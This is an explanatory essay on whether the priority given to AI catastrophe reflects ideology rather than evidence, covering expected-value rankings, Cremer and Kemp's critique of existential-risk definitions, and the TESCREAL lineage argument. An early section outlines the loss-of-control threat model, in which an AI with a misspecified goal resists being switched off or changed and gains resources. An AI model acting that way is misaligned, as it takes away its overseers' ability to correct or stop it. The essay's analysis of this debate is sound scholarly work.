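# Claims that the priority given to AI risk reflects ideology rather than evidence

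## What the claim says and how beliefs and values combine in a ranking

Many people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) rank a catastrophe caused by AI among the world's most urgent problems. Some critics say this ranking reflects ideology rather than evidence. These critics, who otherwise have little in common, include US officials who oppose new AI regulation and academics who want governments to restrain large technology companies.

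In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025), of the University of Tunis, reviews the record of AI from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that the story of existential risk "functions less as science than as ideology", drawing attention away from the concentration of computing power in a few firms. Emil Michael, the US under secretary of defense for research and engineering, put it more bluntly in September 2026, telling Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety come from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that remark alongside President Trump's statement that "the whole thing is a hoax".

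Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Part of the movement now funds and staffs work on AI safety. Interest in AI is strongest among its longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in the strong form of the view, the overriding one. Critics also mention transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities beyond their present limits. A person can hold one of these views without the others. For example, an effective altruist can donate to malaria prevention and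 have no opinion about the far future. Some critics nevertheless treat the views as a single package under the acronym TESCREAL, which *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) expands as transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements.

### What people fear, and who ranks it high

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe how people might cause one by misusing AI or having accidents with it. For example, a model that passes on expert knowledge about deadly pathogens could let a small group, or even one person, make a biological weapon.

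The other route, which gets more attention in the literature, is loss of control. Developers fail to specify exactly what they want, so the system pursues a different goal. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and controls more resources, so it would tend to resist attempts to switch it off or change its goal. If by then it is far better than people at planning and persuasion, they cannot regain control. El Louadi disputes the main steps in this argument.

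Swoboda and colleagues found that people who fear the danger from AI and people who dismiss it both use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. An AI disaster that killed a third of humanity would be a catastrophe but not, on the narrow definition, an existential one, so an estimate of the probability of one can't be used as an estimate for the other.

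The best-known people who raise the concern include Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about it, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Many effective altruists work on safety at the leading AI companies. But the concern extends well beyond the movement. Neither Dario Amodei nor Daniela Amodei, who lead the AI company Anthropic, has identified as an effective altruist, according to Scribner, although the company's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement. And in a *Politico* poll that Nolan and Forlini cite, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. That question was about likelihood, so the result doesn't show how the same people would rank AI against other problems, such as the cost of housing.

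Here, "concerned" describes people who give AI catastrophe a high probability, and "skeptical" describes people who give it a low one. Neither label implies bias. The labels also don't determine how a person ranks AI risk, because the ranking depends on more than probability.

### A simple model of a ranking

Anyone who ranks problems has to combine beliefs about what may happen with a judgment of how much it would matter. The simplest model multiplies three numbers:

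*priority = probability × badness × share of the risk that extra effort removes*

Probability times badness is the expected loss, a case of what decision theorists call expected value. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, define expected value as the value of an outcome multiplied by the probability that it occurs. The remaining factor concerns what extra effort can do about the risk, where "extra effort" means a fixed amount of additional money or work, the same for every problem on the list. A disaster that is certain to happen and that nobody can avert has a priority of zero.

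Three imaginary people, Ana, Ben and Carla, all think that a given sum spent on AI safety would remove 1% of the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. Ana puts the probability of that catastrophe at 10%, while Ben and Carla put it at 0.1%. Ana and Ben count only the 8 billion people now alive. Carla also counts the people who would live later if the catastrophe didn't happen, for a total of 800 billion.

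| | Probability | Lives at stake | Share of risk removed | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 8 billion | 1% | 8 million |
| Ben | 0.1% | 8 billion | 1% | 80,000 |
| Carla | 0.1% | 800 billion | 1% | 8 million |

Ana differs from Ben only in how probable she thinks an AI catastrophe is, and Carla differs from him only in how bad she considers it. Each gives AI safety a hundred times the priority Ben does. Suppose the same money, spent on another program, would save one million lives. Ana and Carla then rank AI safety first, and Ben ranks it second. An observer who knew only these rankings could not tell that Ana and Carla reached theirs for different reasons, or that Carla is as skeptical about AI catastrophe as Ben is.

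Carla's figure of 800 billion future people is modest compared with others in the literature. Cremer and Kemp cite Matheney's low-range estimate of 10<sup>16</sup>, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. With that number, Carla would reach Ana's 8 million expected lives at a probability of 8 in 100 million. A strong longtermist can therefore rank AI catastrophe near the top while thinking it extremely unlikely. This is why critics concerned with values focus on the number of future people counted, although Ana gets the same result without longtermism.

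People can also disagree about how much of a risk effort can remove. El Louadi grades risks by tractability, or how much people can do about them, and gives the misalignment of a superintelligent system a grade of "near-zero". If that is right, the priority of this risk is also close to zero, whatever Ana and Carla think about the other factors. The grade is mostly a prediction about what safety research can achieve, so two people who share the same morals and assign the risk the same probability could still disagree about it. El Louadi does not rank risks by tractability alone. He grades the concentration of power "low" but still includes it among the risks that governments should deal with first.

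Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, sort the premises of arguments into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and evaluations. People use facts, forecasts and causal beliefs to estimate the probability of an event and the share of the risk that effort would remove. They use evaluations to judge how bad the event would be, and definitions to specify which event the probability refers to.

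Real disputes sometimes look like the one between Ana and Ben. Koçak and colleagues compared podcast interviews with two computer scientists, Yann LeCun, who is skeptical, and Roman Yampolskiy, who is concerned. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A speaker's premises are often harder to identify than this, because values tend to go unstated. Across all the interviews, speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones.

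The multiplication itself is open to objection. Cremer and Kemp think that expected-value reasoning is hard to justify when uncertainty is deep. Someone who agrees could accept every number in Carla's row and still refuse to rank a small chance of an enormous loss above a program that will certainly save a million people. That refusal is a judgment about how to decide under uncertainty, which no fact about AI would settle.

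### Three theses under one charge

"The priority given to AI risk is ideological" can mean at least three things:

1. *Open values.* The ranking rests openly on contested values.
2. *Distortion.* Values have distorted the probability estimates.
3. *Discount.* Other people should therefore give those estimates less weight.

Critics and defenders often switch from one thesis to another. Defenders, for example, sometimes answer the thesis about open values as if it were an accusation of bias.

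To establish the open-values thesis, a critic can read how people defend their ranking and then recalculate it with other values. Carla's ranking fails this check because, if only people now alive count, her 8 million falls to 80,000, well below the rival program. Ana's ranking passes because it depends only on the judgment that the deaths of people now alive are very bad, which hardly anyone contests. Much of Cremer and Kemp's case is of this kind. They argue that the study of existential risk relies on a "techno-utopian approach", a framework built on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being), and that few people share it. They also grant that a moral view is not wrong just because it is unrepresentative.

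The distortion thesis is a causal claim that a person with the same evidence but different values would have arrived at a different probability. Published arguments are weak evidence for it, because people seldom write down influences they are unaware of. A survey in which longtermists gave higher probabilities than everyone else would fit the thesis, but it would fit equally well if people became convinced that AI is dangerous before they joined the movement that works on it. A critic needs a way to distinguish these two explanations.

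The discount thesis is about what listeners should do, so anyone who defends it on these grounds needs to know the direction and size of the distortion as well as that it exists. Suppose that fear, or hope for a technological utopia, has doubled Ana's estimate. The corrected figure is 5%, the expected saving is 4 million lives, and AI safety still comes first. Her ranking would flip only if the corrected estimate were below 1.25%, which would take a more than eightfold distortion. A listener might also discount an estimate that values haven't distorted, because the evidence behind it is thin.

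The open-values thesis can be true when the other two are false. Suppose Carla takes the 0.1% figure from a panel of careful forecasters who think longtermism is nonsense. Carla's ranking then depends almost entirely on contested values, but those values have not influenced the probability. A critic would therefore need an ethical argument against the ranking, not a charge that the estimate is biased. The reverse may be true of Ana, whose values are ordinary but whose 10% estimate may partly reflect a wish to be living at the hinge of history.

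Michael argues directly from the origin of the concern to the conclusion that Americans should set it aside, which is the discount thesis without its middle step. Trump's word "hoax" instead amounts to a claim that the probability is about zero, and only evidence about AI, not facts about effective altruists, could support that claim.

### What "ideology" means

The many uses of the word "ideology" may not share a single concept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ideology* (2025). Most of them concern either partiality, a usually unintentional bias, or partisanship, adherence to a cause. The usual source for distinguishing the uses is a passage from the philosopher Raymond Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), reprinted in Eagleton's *Ideology* (1994).

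In the descriptive sense, an ideology is a set of connected beliefs and values held by a group. Saying that a group has one does not praise or criticize it, and in Geuss's broadest version of this sense, every human group has one. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue 2026), a guide for public radio listeners, uses the word in roughly this way to describe a debate among "competing voices and ideologies". A narrower descriptive sense covers only worldviews, meaning beliefs that are widely shared in a group, fit together, are not easily given up, and shape how members act on central questions of life. Strong longtermism plausibly qualifies for those who hold it, and so might a settled conviction that new technologies always turn out to be manageable.

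In the critical sense, an ideology is a kind of delusion that persists because it serves interests or needs, not because it is true. Geuss separates three grounds for that accusation. Epistemic criticism finds fault with the beliefs themselves, for example because people present value judgments as facts. Functional criticism concerns the beliefs' effects, such as supporting an unjust distribution of power. Genetic criticism concerns how people came to hold them.

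El Louadi argues both that the feared events lack evidence, which is an epistemic criticism, and that fear of them shields powerful firms, which is a functional one. The functional criticism has no direct bearing on how probable the events are, since a belief can be convenient for a technology company and still be true. Michael's remark is a genetic criticism, based on the belief's history. Geuss is cautious about this kind of criticism. He allows that an unsavory history is a reason to examine a belief with more than usual care, but not by itself a good ground for rejecting it. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, describe genetic critics as seeking more than this, namely to show that an ideology's history, once known, gives conclusive reasons to reject it.

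The open-values thesis requires only the descriptive sense of "ideology". Carla has a worldview, says so, and ranks problems by it. If she instead passed the ranking off as a plain finding of risk analysis, the epistemic form of the critical sense would apply, and Cremer and Kemp do complain that abstract definitions in the field often mask moral assumptions. The distortion thesis requires the critical sense in both its epistemic and genetic forms, because on this thesis the origin of a belief about the world makes the belief less accurate. The discount thesis requires all of that, plus a reason to think the origin still matters once listeners have examined the evidence themselves.

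Showing that concerned people have an ideology in the descriptive sense does not distinguish them from skeptical people, who have one too. It is harder to show that anyone has an ideology in the critical sense. One difficulty, which Buchanan and Levinson raise, is that critics live in the society they criticize and need some assurance that ideology has not also distorted their own claims.

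## Values in the definition of existential risk

The most detailed case for the open-values thesis is *Democratising Risk*, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp posted in December 2021 and followed with a book chapter in 2024. Both worked in the field they criticize at the time of the posting, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their chapter describes building advanced AI as a "particularly existentially risky course of action". But they argue that the field's founding definition of existential risk contains a moral theory, which affects the dangers researchers study and the remedies they recommend.

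### From three beliefs to a definition

The techno-utopian approach starts from the transhumanist idea that humanity could become longer-lived and more intelligent beings, perhaps biological and perhaps simulated on computers, whose lives would be better than any human life today. Under total utilitarianism, the value of those lives is added up, and a happy life counts the same whoever lives it and whenever they live it, so the more such beings exist, the better. Since almost all of the total value lies in the future, strong longtermists conclude that protecting the future is an overwhelming duty.

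Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilization spreading between the stars could run 10<sup>58</sup> happy simulated lives, compared with 10<sup>16</sup> lives if humanity stays on Earth. Bostrom has argued from such totals that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

He also defined existential risk to match. His 2013 version covers any risk that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for "desirable future development". His list of the ways this could happen shows what he meant by desirable, because every item is a failure to reach "technological maturity" or to use it well afterwards. Technological maturity is the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

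Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe covers more than extinction. If people lived sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, however, need not be one if posthuman successors carried on.

Toby Ord later offered a more neutral wording, in which an existential risk threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He leaves "potential" open, proposing that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to do with its future. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell whether humanity's potential is safe before deciding what that potential is. They also think Ord's examples still reflect the values in Bostrom's definition. In *The Precipice*, Ord treats a permanent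 return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but it is unclear why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. In one respect they prefer Bostrom's version, because readers can see its transhumanism and reject it.

The objection is much weaker against a fear of extinction, which Cremer and Kemp expect most people to want to avoid on almost any moral view. It therefore applies fully to people who worry that AI will stop humanity from ever building a posthuman civilization, but hardly at all to people who worry that AI will kill their children.

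### How unusual these values are

Cremer and Kemp call the combination of the three beliefs a fringe position, but the surveys they cite give this claim weak support at best. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. Total utilitarians must be a smaller group, but the survey doesn't show how common their view is among the public. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, which drew 760 responses, 90% of respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. These figures describe people who join a transhumanist society. They don't show how many others would accept transhumanist ideas, which Cremer and Kemp acknowledge is unknown.

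In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. If the loss of humanity's future matters more than the immediate deaths, the second step, from 80% to 100%, is worse than the first, from no catastrophe to 80%. Among participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States judged the second step worse. People devoted to reducing existential risk consistently took the minority view, so their values differ from the public's on this point.

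The difference shrank when the researchers changed the question. Half of the British participants judged extinction to be uniquely bad after reading a short text that asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% did when told that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future, better than today in every way. Many people who give the ordinary answer may not have thought about the distant future, rather than having decided that it counts for little.

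Cremer and Kemp accept that an unusual moral view may be correct, but they object to it because everyone would have to live with the policies based on it. If moral theories are uncertain and the whole species is at stake, they consider it reckless to let a small group of similar people decide which risks are worth taking.

### How the approach could raise risk

An attempt to reduce one risk can create another, which Cremer and Kemp call a response risk. They see two ways the techno-utopian approach could create such a risk.

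If a permanent failure to develop technology counts as an existential catastrophe, then giving up a dangerous technology for good does not avoid catastrophe. Ord considers AI the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years and acknowledges that slowing or halting its development could help. Yet he recommends research on aligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that has roughly human ability across all areas and does what people intend, rather than a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp suspect that such advice rests on a belief that technology is unstoppable. As a counterexample, they cite the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which followed the United States' use of the technique in Vietnam and seems to have curtailed research. The precedent is encouraging but limited, since companies did not stand to earn trillions of dollars from weather modification.

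The other is through emergency powers. When the loss to be avoided is astronomical, almost any measure can look proportionate. In a 2019 paper on inventions that could by default destroy civilization, Bostrom described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and monitoring officers can send police to intervene. The scenario is hypothetical, but Bostrom listed worldwide real-time surveillance under the paper's policy implications. Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could use the argument. They point out that the threat of nuclear war already led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which governments with more emergency powers saw more deaths, after controlling for the severity and size of the disaster.

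Some of the most worried people have since moved away from the position Cremer and Kemp describe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom, who disputes that proposal in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), says they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So a person can hope for a technologically advanced future without concluding that anyone should build superintelligence soon.

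Cremer and Kemp's remedy is to split the field. Researchers would study what could cause a global catastrophe, and what could turn one into extinction, as questions of fact. How bad extinction would be, and which societies are worth aiming for, would be separate questions for ethics. Risk analysts would state their moral and empirical assumptions openly and borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, where the size of a risk depends on people's exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard itself. Citizens' assemblies would deliberate on proposed policies, and the wider public would have to approve them. Cremer and Kemp think risk analysis will always be partly subjective, so they want readers to be able to see where values enter it.

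### Whether the definition changes the probability

A definition fixes which event people are discussing, and Bostrom's also includes a good deal about how bad that event would be. *Prioritizing risks from AI* (2026), a study of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at 5 billion deaths. A well-informed person should give each of these a different probability simply because they are different events.

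Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes at one in six over the next century. Journalists repeatedly report this as the chance of extinction, although it also covers futures in which humanity survives but loses its potential. This confuses two different events, but it is not a sign that values have biased the estimate. The value of posthuman lives has no bearing on a question such as whether a tenth of humanity will die.

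Values might still affect the probability estimate indirectly. The best argument for this in Cremer and Kemp's chapter starts with the scenarios that researchers choose to study. Someone who cares above all about permanent loss will look for hazards that could wipe out humanity. AI fits well because there is so little data on future AI that nobody can rule out such scenarios. Climate change has far more data behind it, but analysts who ask only whether it could kill everyone tend to set it aside, and so miss how it could combine with wars or failing institutions. After years of this, researchers have written about one danger in much more detail than the rest. Cremer and Kemp conclude that estimates based on so much speculation will partly reflect researchers' preferences and imagination.

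Values can affect risk estimates more directly through beliefs about remedies. Ord arrives at a 10% existential risk from AI by multiplying a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2120 by a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it does. If a serious international effort had an even chance of preventing AGI that would otherwise arrive, the first number would fall to 25% and the result to 5%. Someone who ruled out such an effort because they would hate to see it succeed would keep the 10% estimate, twice what it would otherwise be.

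It is harder to tell whether anyone has actually reasoned this way. Cremer and Kemp can't tell whether the field's pessimism about stopping technology is a sincere forecast or reflects what its members want. Their evidence comes mainly from reading the field's best-known works, and they don't compare the estimates of people who hold techno-utopian values with those of people who don't. The direction of any bias is also unclear. A transhumanist who longs for AGI has a motive to consider it inevitable, but an equally good motive to consider it safe. Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups solve problems better than uniform ones. If so, a uniform field would make larger errors, but those errors could either overstate or understate the risk.

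### How far weaker values go

An early reply to the paper, posted on an effective altruism forum, argued that people can reach similar priorities without the techno-utopian approach. Its example was a person with no interest in posthumans who wants 8 billion unmodified humans to keep living happily on Earth for the next 100,000 years, and who cares about future generations 1% as much as the present one. According to the reply, this person would make the same decisions as a techno-utopian for many practical purposes.

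The ranking formula can be used to check this for the person, here called Dan. If a life lasts 80 years, then 100,000 years contain 1,250 generations of 8 billion, or 10 trillion people. At 1% each, they count for as much as 100 billion people now alive, and adding the present population gives 108 billion. As before, the assumption is that a sum of money would either remove 1% of the risk that AI kills everyone or save a million lives through another program. The last column shows how probable the AI catastrophe must be for the two uses of the money to have equal value.

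| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive (Ana, Ben) | 8 billion | 1.25% |
| Those, plus 100,000 years of people at 1% (Dan) | 108 billion | 0.09% |
| Present and future people equally (Carla) | 800 billion | 0.0125% |
| An Earthbound humanity's long future | 10<sup>16</sup> | 1 in 100 million |

At Ben's skeptical estimate of 0.1%, Dan narrowly ranks AI safety first. At Ana's 10%, he ranks it first by a factor of more than a hundred, and people who care only about the living also rank it first. The reply is therefore right about estimates of a few percent or more but fails for very small ones. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million and still ranks it first must be counting a vast future, and Cremer and Kemp's criticism fully applies to them. Dan's total also depends on AI causing extinction. If AI killed a third of humanity and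 the rest recovered, most of the 100,000 years he counts would remain.

All four rows rely on multiplying, and most people do not seem to set priorities that way. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed small online samples in the United States and China about extinction from any cause. The median American respondent put its probability this century at 5%, well above the first row's break-even point. But when Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American respondent said extinction would have to be 30% likely for preventing it to become society's highest priority. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues got people to lower that threshold from a median of 20% to 9.5%,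 but their priorities did not change.

The public is not entirely consistent about this, since 63% of Americans agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority when the question mentioned no other issue. Still, the results qualify the claim that ordinary values suffice. Ordinary concern for living people is enough if one also accepts setting priorities by expected value, but that rule is itself a contested value.

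### Counting only people now alive

A calculation with present lives alone needs no view about posthumans or the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert in 2026 gave a 2% chance, if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance, if it is rapid, that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die. With 8.2 billion people alive:

*slow progress: 8.2 billion × 10% × 2% = 16.4 million expected deaths*

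*rapid progress: 8.2 billion × 10% × 10% = 82 million expected deaths*

Both results are minimums, because a catastrophe that meets the threshold could kill far more than a tenth of humanity. The deaths are also spread over the rest of the century. By Bostrom's figure, about 170,000 people die every day, and at that rate 82 million people die in sixteen months.

Expected deaths alone don't produce a ranking. If the money in the earlier example removes 1% of this risk, it saves 164,000 lives in expectation under slow progress and 820,000 under rapid progress. The rival program saves a million, which is more than either. Under rapid progress, safety work would save more than the rival program if such a catastrophe killed more than a billion people on average instead of 820 million, but under slow progress the average would have to exceed 5 billion. A defender who relies on present lives has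 to show what safety work costs and how much risk it removes.

Shulman and Thornley apply cost-benefit analysis to a ten-year package of measures they propose for the US government against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The package would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them. At the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. The benefits exceed the cost even if only those to Americans now alive are counted.

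Shulman and Thornley agree with Cremer and Kemp that a government acting on strong longtermism would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and that no democracy would tolerate this. Their own case for spending more doesn't rely on strong longtermism, but it covers a whole package of measures, in which AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, that part would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. This seems achievable, although Shulman and Thornley don't separately estimate how much the AI measures would reduce the risk. Even if the AI measures are worth their cost, that doesn't show they are among the world's most urgent programs.

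In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He starts with a rough lower bound, multiplying the responsiveness of the risk to spending (0.01) by a 1% risk of extinction and by the value of an American's remaining life, which is about 180 times a year's consumption. A responsiveness of 0.01 means that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. The result is that spending 1.8% of GDP could be justified even with no weight on future generations. In most versions of his fuller model, at least 1% of GDP a year is worth spending. The exceptions combine a low risk with ineffective spending. Jones has less evidence for effectiveness than for any other number in the model, and his simulations draw it from almost the entire possible range.

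A count of deaths also omits the good that AI might do. Bostrom, setting future generations aside, supposes that superintelligence could cure aging and raise people's average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeded 97%. His later models allow for safety progress and often recommend waiting, but usually for less than a decade. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's assumptions change the case for delay, but they still make safety work extremely valuable, since each percentage point of risk removed adds 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. The calculation also still depends on transhumanist ideas, because most of the benefit comes from extending life far beyond its present limits. If AI added only 20 years, the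 acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 33%.

All these calculations take the probabilities as given. Shulman and Thornley base much of their picture of the risk on Ord's estimates, whose accuracy Cremer and Kemp see no clear way to judge. They describe the estimates for AI as the most speculative of the three, and note that machine learning researchers' answers in an earlier survey shifted implausibly with small changes in wording. If the experts' 10% is ten times too high, the expected deaths fall from 82 million to 8.2 million.

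## The argument from intellectual lineage: the TESCREAL thesis

While Cremer and Kemp look for values in the definitions and arguments that researchers use, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres trace where the ideas came from. Gebru is a computer scientist known for work on bias in AI, and Torres is a philosopher who was a longtermist for years before turning against the movement. In "The TESCREAL Bundle", published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, they argue that seven related ideologies with roots in eugenics lie behind both the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the fear that it will destroy humanity.

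### Seven overlapping movements

The acronym began as a way to save space. At a 2023 event, transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres illustrated the problem with Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Repeating such a list for every person made the paper unmanageable. The table below is based on Globaia's digest of the paper.

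| Movement | Central idea | People and organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become "posthuman" | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, World Transhumanist Association |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More, Extropy Institute |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass people and cause a rupture in history | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
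| Cosmism | Posthumans and AIs should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and should use that skill to make AI go well | Yudkowsky, the website LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future matters more than almost anything else | Bostrom, MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

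"Rationalism" here refers to an online community founded in 2009 and has little to do with the older philosophical doctrine that reason is a source of knowledge.

The seven movements share no single belief. Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, but Gebru said at the same event that rationalists and effective altruists need not be transhumanists. She thought the movements shared a utilitarian urge to maximize something. Torres replied that a person can be a transhumanist or an effective altruist without being a utilitarian. The movements are connected mostly through people and institutions. For example, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s.

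### From eugenics to the AI companies

Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper under the same title, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to the summary, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton, who wrote in the decades after Darwin. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they considered desirable to have children and tried to stop people they considered unfit from doing so. The second wave came in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within one generation. They consider the TESCREAL movements an example of the second wave.

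Gebru and Torres link eugenics to transhumanism through Julian Huxley, a biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. They also argue that the attitudes of first-wave eugenics survived. In 1996, leading members of the Extropian mailing list ranked races by intelligence, while others worried that the media would call transhumanists neo-Nazis. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk lists "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children than intelligent ones. According to Carla Zoe Cremer, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people, called PELTIV, that subtracted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. By her account, people who worked on AI got the highest scores, and people who worked on poverty or climate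 got low ones.

Transhumanists answer that they want individuals to choose enhancements freely, whereas the old eugenicists used force. Torres doubts that enhancement would stay voluntary.

The evidence for a shared lineage is much stronger for some parts of TESCREAL than for others. Huxley directly connects transhumanism to eugenics. Effective altruism began with calculations about charity for the global poor and became linked to the other movements later, through shared members and a shared interest in AI. PELTIV is good evidence that one organization valued people by IQ, but a person can inherit an idea from eugenicists without inheriting their prejudice. The clearest example is statistics. The reading list in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's own institute, DAIR, includes an article on how eugenics shaped the field. Galton introduced the idea of correlation, and researchers who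 study racial bias in algorithms routinely use it.

The evidence about the AI companies is stronger. In Gebru's account, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel helped fund DeepMind, whose founders explicitly aimed to build AGI. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others became alarmed and started OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, much of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who later went to prison for fraud. In each case, people who feared AGI responded by trying to build it themselves. *Whose Safety?* also argues that the threat of apocalypse spurs members of the bundle to develop AGI first.

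Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. Transhumanism descends from eugenics, and the other six movements share its people, texts and funders.
2. These movements promise a utopia that AGI will deliver, and warn that AGI built wrongly will destroy humanity.
3. People from these movements founded, funded and staffed the leading AGI companies.
4. So the race to build AGI and the fear of AGI come from one worldview.

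Gebru and Torres call the utopia and the apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". They accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs, or don't know how close they are to people who do, but they claim that the ideologies drive the race anyway.

Some later research supports the second step, at least for company leaders. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) analyzed 14 texts by top AI industry executives and found that ten combined a nearly utopian vision of the future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. One of them, a 2024 essay by OpenAI's Sam Altman, seems to have been meant to counter dystopian fears. The texts are therefore much better evidence of these leaders' hopes for AI than of their fears about it.

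The four steps don't address whether AGI would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres argue separately that it would be, because engineers test a system against its intended uses, and a system meant to do everything has no defined uses, so nobody can design adequate tests for it. They want developers to build systems with narrow, well-defined purposes instead. This argument doesn't depend on lineage, and many people concerned about AI risk would agree with it.

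### Salvation, apocalypse and a chosen few

Gebru and Torres also compare the bundle to a religion. It has a paradise, in which people live extremely long lives and spread among the stars, and an apocalypse, in which a misaligned AGI kills everyone. It also has a small group who believe they can bring about the first and prevent the second. Torres recalls people in the movement talking about "saving humanity" and describes the attitude as a kind of messianism. In Torres's view, twentieth-century atheists invented this faith because they missed the meaning and hope that religion had given other people.

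Maréchal (2026) also takes up the comparison in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describing a "cult of AI" whose members expect all-knowing machines, hope to upload their minds and look forward to posthuman successors. Maréchal thinks officials avoid the subject because the beliefs sound too bizarre to discuss in polite company, while billionaires who hold them direct trillions of dollars of investment. The article responds partly to the stock market debut of Musk's SpaceX, whose pitch to investors relied heavily on the promise of AGI.

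Maréchal also traces to the cult the much more ordinary belief that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. But a programmer with no interest in mind uploading could conclude this from watching what AI systems now do.

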